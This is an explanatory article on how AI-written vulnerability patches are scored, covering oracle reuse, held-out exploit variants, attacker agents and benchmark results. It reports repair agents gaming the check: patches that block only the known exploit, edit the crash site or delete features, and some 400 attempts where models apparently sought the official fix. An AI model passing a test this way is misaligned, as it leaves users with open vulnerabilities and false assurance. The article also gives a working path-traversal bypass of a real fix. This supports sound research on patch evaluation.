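# Held-out exploits and attacker agents for scoring vulnerability patches

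## What is a vulnerability patch tested against, and why can a single exploit mislead?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do harm, such as leaking the contents of its memory, writing a file where it shouldn't, or running the attacker's commands. Developers remove a vulnerability by changing the source code, and this change is called a patch. The official fix is the patch that the program's own developers release. Publicly reported vulnerabilities usually have an identifier, such as CVE-2022-4244, from a shared catalogue.

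People usually show that a vulnerability is real by building a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or small test program that demonstrates the harmful effect when run. Many papers call this a proof of concept (PoC). Examples include a malformed image that crashes an image library and a short program that unpacks a doctored archive and then finds a file in the wrong directory. Patching researchers also call a PoV an exploit, even if it only crashes the program.

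Language models now write patches too. A repair agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly read and edit code and run commands until it signals that it is finished or its budget runs out. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) describe the typical task in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. The agent gets a written description of the bug, a copy of the code from before the fix, and sometimes the PoV and instructions for building and testing the project. An automatic test then determines whether the patch counts as a success.

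### The usual test

The test has four steps and runs inside a test harness, which is the scripts and isolated container that build the program, feed it inputs and record what happens.

1. Apply the patch to a clean copy of the vulnerable code.
2. Build the program. A patch that does not compile fails here.
3. Run the known exploit, which is the PoV that the repair agent received or built for itself before it wrote the patch. The harmful effect should no longer appear.
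4. Run the regression tests, which check whether behaviour that worked before the patch still works.

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) finds that most leading repair systems, including PatchAgent and San2Patch, check a patch against the program's test suite *T* and a known exploit *poc*. The patch counts as correct if the patched program passes every test in *T* and *poc* no longer works. Some others, such as CodeRover-S and SAVER, check only the exploit. In their survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, Le and colleagues list SEC-bench and ARVO among those that also judge a patch by one exploit alone.

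The rule has lasted because the alternatives have drawbacks. An expert who reads the patch beside the official fix probably gives the most accurate verdict, but expert time is expensive, and studies that rely on it tend to check only a sample. Textual similarity to the official fix is easy to compute but a poor guide to whether a patch works, since one wrong variable name can make a near-identical patch useless. The four-step test runs unattended and resembles what large projects already do before they accept a change.

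Step 3 is easy to get wrong. For memory errors in C and C++, the harness usually relies on a sanitizer, a tool that testers compile into a special version of the program. It stops the program and reports the error when the program misuses memory or another resource. Many vulnerabilities never cause a crash, though. If a flaw lets an attacker write a file outside a permitted directory, for example, the PoV itself has to check for that file. An exploit can also fail while the flaw remains, because the build timed out or a file was missing. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) therefore record each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and give a patch no credit for an inconclusive run. Le and colleagues run every PoV ten times because some flaws, such as those that depend on the timing of parallel operations, show up only on some runs.

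### One exploit out of many

Even if all of these steps work correctly, they can miss an incomplete patch. Let *E* be the set of all inputs that trigger the vulnerability, and let *e*₀ be the known exploit. A complete patch stops every input in *E* from working, but step 3 shows only that *e*₀ no longer works. The regression tests in step 4 mostly exercise ordinary uses of the program, which lie outside *E*, so a patch can pass all of them and still leave the rest of *E* working.

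A single exploit can be fair evidence about the others if it is picked blind, but *e*₀ is not. The repair agent has often had access to *e*₀ throughout, and may have rerun it after every edit until it stopped working. An oracle is whatever decides between pass and fail, and Iranmanesh and colleagues use the term oracle reuse for using the same exploit to guide the patch and then to test it.

Very different patches can therefore get the same score on a benchmark that counts passes. A patch may reject only the particular input. It may close the code path that this input took but leave a neighbouring path open. Or it may remove the cause, so that nothing in *E* works any more. Le and colleagues add that a patch that simply disables the affected feature can also pass.

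### The plexus-utils flaw

A flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library used by the popular build tool Maven and much of the software around it, shows the difference. Its `Expand` class unpacks ZIP archives. Whoever makes an archive chooses the name of each file entry, and the name may contain `../`, which means "go up one directory" in a file path. `Expand` joined the entry name to the extraction directory and opened the resulting path for writing without checking where it led. If a user unpacked an archive into `/tmp/x/target` and it held an entry named `../escape.txt`, the file landed in `/tmp/x/escape.txt`, outside the chosen directory. Flaws that let an input reach outside its permitted directory are called path traversal, and the archive version is known as zip slip.

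Weimer (2013), in *plexus-utils*, a report on Red Hat's bug tracker, pointed out the missing check and suggested removing the class altogether, since it seemed to have no users left, "not even a test case". Two years later the developer responsible for the package closed the report as a feature request and passed it on to the library's own project. The official fix arrived in 2016 with version 3.0.24, and GitLab's *CVE-2022-4244* (2023) lists all earlier versions as vulnerable. The fix was a single condition, placed just before the file is opened:

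```java
if (!f.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
    throw new IOException(...);
```

The check rejects an entry unless the full path of the new file begins with the full path of the extraction directory. The reported attack fails because `/tmp/x/escape.txt` does not begin with `/tmp/x/target`. Longer chains such as `../../escape.txt` also fail, because they put the file in a higher directory, where its path still does not begin with `/tmp/x/target`.

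But `startsWith` compares characters without checking where a directory name ends. An entry named `../target_EVIL/f` resolves to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a sibling of the extraction directory. Because that path begins with `/tmp/x/target`, the comparison returns true and `Expand` writes the file outside the target.

The second fix came in November 2025. openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) preserves the commit, which names GitHub's Copilot coding agent as its author alongside a human co-author. The new condition reads:

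```java
if (!canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
        && !canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath))
```

A canonical path is the full path after the system has resolved every `..` and symbolic link. The important addition is `File.separator`, the slash after the target directory's path. Because `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not begin with `/tmp/x/target/`, the check now rejects the sibling but still accepts files inside the target. The second line allows the extraction directory itself, whose path has no slash at the end.

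Set beside these two a deliberately bad patch, invented for comparison, that refuses any entry with the exact name `../escape.txt`:

| Entry in the archive | Refuse the exact name | 2016 prefix check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../escape.txt` (known exploit) | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| `../../escape.txt` | written outside | blocked | blocked |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | written outside | written outside | blocked |
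| `docs/readme.txt` (harmless) | extracted | extracted | extracted |

The usual test covers the top row, and the bottom row if the project has a test for it. The three columns agree on both rows. This project may not have had a test for the bottom row. Weimer had found no test case for the class in 2013, and the 2025 commit had to create the test file `ExpandTest.java`.

Extra exploits would have helped in 2016 only if they were of the right kind. Ten more entries with ever longer chains of `../` would not have exposed the flaw, because the prefix check would have stopped them all. The entry that defeats the check differs from the reported one in where it lands, and finding it requires asking what boundary the code is supposed to enforce. Iranmanesh and colleagues also conclude that the 2016 developers understood the weakness and found the right line of code but drew the boundary wrongly.

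The remaining hole was narrower than the original. An attacker had to know or guess the name of the extraction directory, and could reach only neighbouring paths whose names begin with that name. Yet the second flaw has the higher published severity rating. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 8.8 out of 10, while GitLab rates the first flaw 7.5. The second fix came nine and a half years after the first, and Iranmanesh and colleagues found the same missing separator in other projects' official fixes.

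The 2025 commit also added four tests: one for an entry whose path points to a parent directory, one for an absolute path, one for a similarly named directory, and one for a normal archive that must still unpack. The third is the exploit that the 2016 check would have failed to stop. In the first, the entry `../../evil.txt` would land two levels above the extraction directory, but the test checks for the stray file only one level up, so that check would pass whether or not the attack worked. The test still works because it also requires the unpacking to stop with an error. This mistake is easy to make in a PoV, and a PoV that checks the wrong place will report a vulnerable program as safe.

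Iranmanesh and colleagues gave the original flaw to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a single pass and without an exploit to work from, it wrote a patch that also blocked the sibling path, though it may have seen the case in training. The example shows that the usual test would have accepted either patch and that the developers' own fix can be the incomplete one, but not that current models repeat the 2016 mistake.

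### Overfitting before language models

Program repair had this problem long before language models wrote patches. Many earlier repair tools generated candidate edits, ran the project's tests on each, and kept one that passed. They would accept any edit that passed the tests, including one that deleted the code a failing test was exercising. Researchers called this overfitting, a term from statistics for a model that fits the data it was built on but fails on new data. They called a patch that passes the available tests "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one. Iranmanesh and colleagues trace the finding to two 2015 papers, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Qi and colleagues. By 2017, other researchers were generating additional tests to expose overfitted patches, an approach close to scoring a patch on exploits that its author has not seen.

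Researchers disagree about whether language models overfit in the same way. Yu and colleagues cite recent claims that they overfit less because they have learned from code across many projects. They are not persuaded, partly because the research behind those claims largely leaves out C and C++. In their own experiments, over 40% of the patches that passed the usual test failed the developer's test, which developers add together with the official fix. Some of those failures differ in kind from the plexus-utils gap. In one PHP case, a patch stops a crash in the function `range()` by rejecting every mixed pair of arguments, including pairs that PHP is meant to accept.

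An overfitted patch is more harmful when it fixes a vulnerability than when it fixes an ordinary bug. An input that still fails after an ordinary fix stays hidden until a user happens on it, but people search for such inputs after a security fix, and a published patch shows them which lines to start from. Le and colleagues therefore rate a patch that blocks only the known exploit and also damages a feature as worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance.

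Researchers have responded by changing the test in three ways. They test the patch against exploit variants in addition to the original exploit. These variants attack the same vulnerability with a different payload, encoding, entry point or code path. They also hold some exploits out, so the repair agent never sees the PoVs used to score its patch. Finally, they use an attacker agent, a second language-model system, to search the patched program for a bypass, which is a PoV that still works even though the patch blocks the known exploit.

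## How often do patches that stop the known exploit leave the vulnerability open?

In *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 213 repair tasks in C and C++ projects, about one in five patches that stopped the known exploit still allowed a crash on a related input, averaged over the 11 agents tested. For the agent that solved the most tasks, the figure was 16%, but hand review of some of its other patches puts the share that left the vulnerability at least partly open nearer 30%. This is the closest measurement because few studies report results only for patches that stop the known exploit. Most also count patches that never stopped it, or that fixed the vulnerability but broke something else.

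### Repairing the place where the program crashes

Shen and colleagues started from SEC-bench, a set of 300 tasks in which a patch passes if it stops the one supplied exploit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks when running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. To see how, the researchers compared the functions it had edited with the crash trace, which lists the function calls in progress when a sanitizer stops the program. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw in a function that was not in the trace. Yet 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks edited a function in the trace and stopped the exploit.

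One example is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in the Ruby interpreter mruby. Its compiler translates Ruby code into simple instructions, which its virtual machine runs. When a call has up to 14 arguments, each is passed in its own slot. When it has 15 or more, the compiler should pack them all into one array. In one case the compiler used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. Because there were 15, the virtual machine treated the first slot as an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

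The developers corrected the threshold in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash had occurred, to confirm that the first slot held an array. This stops the reported crash, which came from assigning to part of a string. But the agent did not change other routines in the virtual machine that also read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. And if the first argument is an array, it passes the new check and the method silently runs on the wrong arguments.

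### The PatchBench results

Shen and colleagues built their benchmark from vulnerabilities like this one. They kept a vulnerability only if the developers' fix lay off the crash trace. They also compared the functions active when the program first reached the fixed code, *F*ₚ, with those active at the crash, *F*꜀, and required that the two sets share at most half of their combined members:

|*F*ₚ ∩ *F*꜀| / |*F*ₚ ∪ *F*꜀| ≤ ½

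They then moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a fix recalled from training would no longer fit. Finally, they prepared a reference patch by hand for each task. The agent received the code, the sanitizer's report, the known exploit, and commands to rebuild the program and rerun that exploit without limit.

Each finished patch was tested on two sets of inputs. The first contained the known exploit and variants that the agent had not received, typically a few dozen. All crashed the vulnerable program but not the reference version. The second contained harmless inputs, on which the patched program had to produce the same output as the reference version without any sanitizer error. The project's own unit tests also had to pass. A task counted as solved only if the patch met all the conditions.

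The table shows five of the agents. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenHands is an open-source one that works with different models. The last column follows from the first two columns of figures.

| Agent and model | Stops the known exploit | Also stops the variants | Solves the task | Share of exploit-stopping patches that fail on a variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 16% |
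| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 17% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 23% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 27% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 22% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 21% |

Shen and colleagues put the inflation at 1.83 times (83.1% divided by 45.3%). That ratio overstates how many vulnerabilities stay open, because it also counts patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed what the program does for ordinary users. Scoring patches only against the known exploit also ranks agents badly. GPT-5 in OpenHands stopped far more known exploits than Gemini 3.5 Flash did but solved slightly fewer tasks.

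The figures in the last column, on the other hand, are probably too low. Codex stopped the known exploit in 207 tasks, but 33 of those patches failed on a variant. Another 18 stopped every variant and passed the unit tests, but gave different output from the reference version on harmless inputs. Shen and colleagues read all 18 and concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability. They also reviewed the patches that had passed everything, and judged that 7.1% of them, about nine, left the root cause partly unfixed. The total is 60 of 207, or 29%. Some of those 60 may leave nothing to exploit, since a patch can miss the root cause and still block every harmful input. Some of the 30 or so patches that failed the behaviour checks in other ways may also leave the vulnerability open.

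When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the share of tasks Codex solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and most of the other failures remained. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 agents solved under the original limits.

These rates describe vulnerabilities that the researchers picked because the crash report points to the wrong place, which is true of fewer than a third of SEC-bench tasks. A patch at the crash site is more likely to be correct when the crash and its cause are in the same function, so the share of vulnerabilities left open is probably lower across all memory errors.

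### Four types of failed patch

Shen and colleagues sorted the patches that stopped the known exploit and then failed.

The most common type of failure is an incomplete local check. The agent adds a bounds check, a resize or an early return near the line in the crash report, but bad values still reach the same bug by another route. In the chemistry library rdkit, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other crashing inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays. Incomplete checks account for 41 of Codex's 81 failures, 47 of 87 for Claude Code and 39 of 72 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because only 33 Codex patches failed on a variant, at least eight of its 41 incomplete checks must have stopped every variant and failed on behaviour.

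Other patches stop all the crashes but are in the wrong place, so the program keeps producing malformed results or starts producing new ones. Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that could skip a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which removed the overflow but made the function return a different number of faces.

Some agents delete the dangerous code. This can be the correct fix, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the second free must be removed. But in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, the repair system Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections, so the exploit failed because the feature no longer existed.

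The remaining type is an overly broad check that rejects valid inputs along with malicious ones, like the PHP `range()` patch that Yu and colleagues described. Shen and colleagues found this type less often, because agents usually wrote checks that were too narrow.

### 1Password's test on six recent vulnerabilities

The most widely reported figures come from 1Password, which sells a password manager and other security products. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a study that the company published in August and updated in October. The study covered six vulnerabilities, one each in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ messaging system, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. All were recent enough that the models had probably not seen the fixes in training, and each fix required changes across several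 files, functions or code paths.

The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 under three environment settings and nine prompts per vulnerability, and ran each combination 20 times. That gives 540 patches per model and vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix. They had expected a success rate above 67%.

Just over half of the remaining 6,080 patches left the original vulnerability open. Overall, 26.0% fixed it cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed the application's behaviour, and 53.9% left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both. SANS NewsBites (2026), a newsletter from a security training organisation, breaks down the last group: of the 6,080 patches, 49.3% did not fix the vulnerability, 2.1% did not fix it and added another, and 2.3% fixed it but added another.

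That figure isn't comparable to PatchBench's one in five because it covers every patch, including those that failed to stop even the known exploit. The results within the "fixed" groups are more relevant to shallow repair. 1Password reports that more than a third of these apparent fixes were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place.

Spring AI, a Java framework for building applications on language models, is the clearest case. The vulnerable code passed user input to an expression evaluator, a component that executes short pieces of code written as text, so an attacker could submit an expression that ran commands on the server. Both models often responded by escaping certain characters in the input, which marks them to be read as plain text. This may well stop the malicious string in the known exploit, but the evaluator can still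 run dangerous code, and an attacker who finds a form of input that the escaping misses can run commands again. The proper fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. 1Password still counts fragile patches as fixes because it did not show that every one has a bypass. On its stricter count, only 17% of all the patches were robust.

The researchers also varied what they told the models. Only 31% of patches were clean even when the models had carefully checked information about the vulnerability and the right approach to fixing it. With wrong information about the cause or the fix, 15% were clean. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* quotes the researchers as writing that the models "often addressed only a subset of vulnerable code paths".

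The exact percentages depend on how accurately the patches were graded. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the full paper, reports that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, the official fix used as the answer key contained a small counting error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 783 patches from the two models, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in only 24. They also passed many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code. Both mistakes inflate the measured rate of clean fixes, so the true rate could be below 26%. With agreement this low, though, the graders may also have failed good patches elsewhere.

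flyingpenguin accuses the company of deliberate deception, which is hard to square with the fact that the researchers published these grading errors themselves. The post also gives 65.0% as the fix rate with correct guidance, far above 1Password's 31%, and does not explain the difference. Its complaint that the study has no human baseline is fair. Without one, 26% can't show whether models are worse at these repairs than the people who normally make them.

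Another criticism is that the study's settings held the agents back. 1Password used default tool settings and cost limits, and now acknowledges that these may have restricted what the agents could produce. A commentator in SANS NewsBites reports much better results when a skilled reviewer challenges each patch and sends it back for improvement. CyberScoop notes that the study did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Mythos. The results are good evidence that one unattended attempt at a hard repair often falls short, but weaker evidence about what a well-equipped agent can do.

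### An earlier benchmark with a laxer test

A year earlier, scores were much lower even though the test was easier to pass. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects, each with a working exploit. A repair succeeded if the exploit worked in a container with the original code and failed in one with the patched code. The benchmark used no variants of the exploits and did not require regression tests to pass, so a patch that broke the program could have counted as a success.

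The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on five of the 23, and the average success rate was about 7%. Most attempts failed too early to show whether the patch was shallow. Each model saw only the vulnerable files and had to find the flaw and write a correctly formatted patch. DeepSeek V3 found no vulnerability or gave no patch in 87% of cases. Other models formatted their patches so badly that the harness could not apply them. When Wang and colleagues let a model work in several rounds with feedback, it produced more usable patches, but few of them stopped the exploit.

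Newer agents rarely fail that early when they have an exploit to work from, as the 97% scores on PatchBench show, and they do fairly well without one. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted vulnerabilities in real projects and gave agents the code and a description of what an attacker might try, but not the type, location or number of the flaws. An attempt passed if it blocked exploits for the planted flaws and the functionality tests still passed. Over 250 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 64.2%. Better models explain only part of the rise since 2025. The newer agents can also explore a whole project, run commands and revise their work, none of which the models in Wang and colleagues' main experiment could do.

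### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study | What the model starts with | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Code, crash report and known exploit | A variant still crashes the program, or its behaviour differs from the reference version | 59.2% solved by the best agent |
| 1Password | Information of varying accuracy about the flaw and its fix | The flaw remains or a new one appears; changed behaviour has its own category | 26.0% clean fixes across two models |
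| Wang and colleagues | Only the vulnerable files | No usable patch, or the original exploit still works | 5 of 23 fixed by the best model |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Code and a description of the threats | An exploit still works or a functionality test fails | 67.1% passed by the best agent |

The same patch can get a different verdict in each study. The Spring AI patch, which escapes characters, would pass Wang and colleagues' test if it stopped the original exploit. It would fail a test like PatchBench's if one of the variants got through, or if the escaping changed the output on harmless inputs or made a unit test fail. 1Password would call it a fix and note that it is fragile. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent declines the task, perhaps because a safety filter intervenes, so not every failure they count is a shallow patch.

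The studies' vulnerabilities differ as much as their rules. PatchBench covers memory errors with misleading crash reports, and 1Password picked flaws with complicated fixes. 1Password's 6,080 patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely among them. More runs would give a more precise rate for those six but would do little to predict the rate for other vulnerabilities.

The failure rate of over 40% on the developer's test in Yu and colleagues' experiments measures something different from the 41% bypass rate that Iranmanesh and colleagues report for an attacker agent. A patch can fail a developer's test because it broke a feature, while a bypass rate also depends on how good the attacker is at finding a bypass.

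## How are new variants of an exploit made and checked?

A useful variant attacks the same vulnerability as the known exploit but could still work against a poor patch that stops the known exploit. If it attacks a different vulnerability, its success is not evidence against the patch. Software can produce thousands of altered versions of an exploit an hour, but showing that one still attacks the same vulnerability is harder and sometimes requires a person's judgement.

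*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents build PoVs for 1,507 known vulnerabilities, describes a simple example in the image program GraphicsMagick. An MNG animation file consists of blocks called chunks, and the chunk that starts a loop should hold at least five bytes. GraphicsMagick read five bytes from any loop chunk that was not empty, so a shorter one made it read past the end of the chunk's memory. The official fix first checks that the chunk holds at least five bytes. The known exploit is a file with a one-byte loop chunk. A patch that refused only one-byte loop chunks would stop that file, but loop chunks of two, three or four bytes should still trigger the flaw.

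### Changing a file that crashes the program

The simplest source of variants is a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes, usually with a sanitizer's help. Testers give it the crashing file as a starting point, called a seed. The fuzzer copies the seed, changes some bytes at random, runs the program on the copy, and keeps the copy if the program crashes. A grey-box fuzzer also tracks which parts of the program each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed even if the program didn't crash.

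Fuzzing runs unattended, but most random changes spoil the file. If the fuzzer damages the signature at the start of the MNG file, GraphicsMagick rejects it before reaching the loop chunk. Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues point out in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) that fuzzers need experts to supply good seeds and a description of the input format, and that they often fail to reach deeply nested flaws. Many of the copies that do crash the program are also poor tests. If the fuzzer changed only a byte that the faulty code never reads, any patch that stops the original file will also stop the copy.

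Format-aware mutation avoids some of this waste. The tool follows the file format's rules, so when it changes one field it can also correct the lengths and checksums that depend on it. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a repair system that combines format-aware mutation with templates for common types of memory error. The system runs each variant, then records whether the flaw appeared and how the program failed. For the MNG flaw, a sensible set of variants would have chunk lengths on both sides of the five-byte limit.

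Concolic (concrete and symbolic) execution finds such values from the code. It runs the program on a real input while treating parts of that input as unknowns.

1. Run the program on the known exploit.
2. At each branch, record the condition that the input met. In the MNG case these include a valid signature, the right type of chunk and a length above zero. The full list is the path condition.
3. Edit the list. Reversing a condition leads to a different branch. Adding one, such as a length below five but not equal to one, asks for a different input on the same path.
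4. Pass the list to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting every condition, and build a new input from its answer.
5. Run the new input and repeat.

This method can directly find the chunk lengths that a random search would find only by luck. But the number of paths multiplies with every branch in the program, and Desai and colleagues note that the tools often need an expert to model the program's environment by hand.

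### Changing the payload or the route

None of these methods suits the plexus-utils flaw very well. Writing a file into a neighbouring directory causes no crash, and a random change to an entry name is unlikely to produce a path into a directory whose name begins with the target's. For such flaws, the person or model writing the variants has to work out what the attacker wants and how else the program might allow it.

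A variant can keep the exploit's route and change the payload, which is the part of the input that does the harm. For example, a path traversal exploit can use an absolute path where the original used `../`. A variant can also keep the payload and change its encoding, so that a filter no longer detects it but the program still decodes it to the same thing. These variants test repairs like the Spring AI patches that escaped certain characters.

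Other variants keep the payload but reach the dangerous operation by a different route. They may enter through another function that accepts outside data, or follow a sibling path, which is a neighbouring piece of code with the same mistake. Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of a patch that protects one dangerous operation but leaves a similar one reachable. These variants expose checks that are in the wrong place, whereas changed payloads and encodings mostly expose badly written ones.

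Writing these variants by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. Language models can now do some of the work. An agent reads the code, writes a candidate, runs it against the vulnerable program and revises it based on the output. In the GraphicsMagick case, an agent located the code that handles loop chunks and found a sample MNG file among the project's tests. It first built a file with an empty chunk, but the program skips empty chunks, so nothing happened. It then added one byte and got the crash.

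The best agents in CyberGym's experiments, which used models from 2025 and earlier, reproduced about a fifth of the vulnerabilities. Desai and colleagues reproduced 64.6% of a subset of 203 with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3.2, by giving it the location of the flaw, an automated analysis of the surrounding code, and a report after each failed attempt showing which code the input had reached. Exploits can also come from rival teams, as in the AI Cyber Challenge, where the US defence research agency DARPA tested patches against exploits pooled from the other competitors.

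### Extra inputs inside repair tools

Repair researchers first used generated inputs to choose between candidate patches. *Program Repair* (2022), a survey of the field, explains that one such tool, Fix2Fit, can discard a patch without asking a developer if the patched program still crashes on a generated input. Fix2Fit runs the candidates with sanitizers to catch memory errors that wouldn't otherwise cause a crash, so it can reject more bad patches. A patch that survives may still be wrong, since a program can behave incorrectly without misusing memory.

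*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) uses fuzzing to search for both patches and inputs that test them. The search tries many candidate patches without recompiling the program for each one, while a grey-box fuzzer generates more inputs to rule out patches that fit only the original tests. On the VulnLoc benchmark, this method repaired vulnerabilities more effectively than several other tools, including Fix2Fit and CPR (concolic program repair).

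ExtractFix and VulnFix also start from a failing run, but they use it to derive a condition that the repaired program must satisfy. For the MNG flaw, the condition would be that the chunk holds at least five bytes. A correct condition covers every input that reaches the faulty line, including inputs that no one has generated. However, whether the condition is correct depends on the tool's analysis of the failure, and a condition at one line doesn't protect a sibling path elsewhere.

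*ContraFix* uses its variants to find such a condition. It looks for two inputs that pass through the same code, only one of which triggers the flaw, and compares the program's internal values in the two runs. With MNG files of four and five bytes, the comparison would identify the chunk's length as the difference. The repair model then bases its patch on that difference.

All these systems use the extra inputs to help make the patch, so those inputs can't also serve as held-out exploits for scoring it. According to a survey of repair systems by Yu and colleagues, ExtractFix's evaluation judged finished patches by the known exploit alone, while the evaluations of Fix2Fit, VulnFix and CPR also used the program's functional tests.

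AutoPatchBench, Meta's (2025) benchmark, uses fuzzing as part of its scoring. It covers C and C++ bugs from the ARVO collection that were originally found by fuzzing. After a model writes a patch, the benchmark's tools fuzz the patched program and compare its behaviour with that of a reference to check for broken features. The fuzzer generates new inputs after the model has finished, so the model can't have seen them. But a crash found this way could come from a different bug, and a run without a crash may only mean that the fuzzer didn't get far enough. Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a vulnerability in the projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests continuously. A benchmark has much less time per patch, although starting from a known crash should help.

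### Variants of the vulnerable code

Some studies that test models on "variants" change the program and keep the exploit. For example, *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) used 15 real vulnerabilities in Java projects and 41 artificial ones derived from them. Garg and others had made the artificial ones earlier by using CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to alter the repaired code so that the flaw returned.

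One of the real flaws let a parameter in a web address insert `..` into a path. The developers' fix checks the assembled path for `..`. The artificial version keeps this check but applies it to the parameter's name, so it misses the `..`. The same proof-of-vulnerability (PoV) tests expose both the real flaw and the artificial one. Garg and others required the test failures to match exactly, including the wording of the error message, and only about 4% of several thousand candidates met this requirement.

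The 14 models, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, repaired the real vulnerabilities more often than the artificial ones. Each model saw only the vulnerable function and had one attempt. The result suggests that success on a famous vulnerability doesn't always carry over to slightly different code, perhaps because models remember published fixes. Shen and colleagues rewrote the code around PatchBench's vulnerabilities to make remembered fixes less useful. Garg and Degiovanni judged every patch by the original PoV tests, so a patch tailored to those attacks would have passed. A benchmark can both rewrite the code to test whether a model relies on memory and vary the exploit to test how much of the vulnerability its patch closes.

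### Running a variant and reading the result

Before using a variant to score patches, someone has to certify it by running it on versions of the program whose status is already known. The most explicit rules are for VulnRepairBench, the benchmark Iranmanesh and colleagues built to test their repair system, P2PATCH. Each run is classified as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A run counts as blocked only if the PoV ran properly and the harmful effect did not appear.

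A PoV must enter through a part of the product that outsiders can use, and it must test directly for the harmful effect. An agent's opinion that the source code looks vulnerable doesn't count, and neither does a test that the attacker wrote to fail regardless of how the code behaves.

Broken runs get an inconclusive verdict. Counting them as blocked would let a patch earn points by breaking the build or deleting the harness, and counting them as reproduced would report every tool failure as an open vulnerability.

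Certification then takes two runs, one on the vulnerable version and one on the version with the official fix:

| Vulnerable version | Officially fixed version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | Blocked | Fix-closed exploit |
| Reproduced | Reproduced | Candidate residual exploit |
| Reproduced | Inconclusive | Not certified |
| Blocked or inconclusive | Any | Not certified |

In the plexus-utils case, an archive with the entry `../escape.txt` counts as a fix-closed exploit because the 2016 fix stops it. An archive with `../target_EVIL/f` gets past that fix, so it is residual. VulnRepairBench has three fix-closed exploits and one residual exploit for this vulnerability.

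With fix-closed exploits, a scorer can use the official fix without comparing its text with the model's patch, since two patches can look completely different and block the same attacks. But if a benchmark has only fix-closed exploits, no patch can score higher on security than the official fix, and one that repeats the developers' oversight gets full marks. With residual exploits, a patch can earn credit for blocking attacks the official fix misses. A patch that fails to stop a residual exploit has done no worse than the official fix on that attack, so Iranmanesh and colleagues report results for the two kinds of exploit separately.

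### Do two exploits attack the same vulnerability?

A fix-closed exploit probably attacks the vulnerability that the official fix was meant to close, because it stopped working once the developers changed the code. CyberGym also relies on this inference, and counts a PoV as a success only if it crashes the program before the patch and not after it. The inference can fail if the same change also repaired a second flaw, so Wang and colleagues removed cases in which the developers' description mentioned more than one fix.

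The rule gives the wrong answer when the official fix is incomplete. *PoCo* (2025), a paper on exploits for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), uses a similar check. If an exploit still works after the developers' patch, the check treats it as aimed at a different flaw. *PoCo* acknowledges that a correct exploit can survive an incomplete patch. For plexus-utils, a rule like this would discard `../target_EVIL/f`, the only exploit that exposes the mistake in the 2016 fix.

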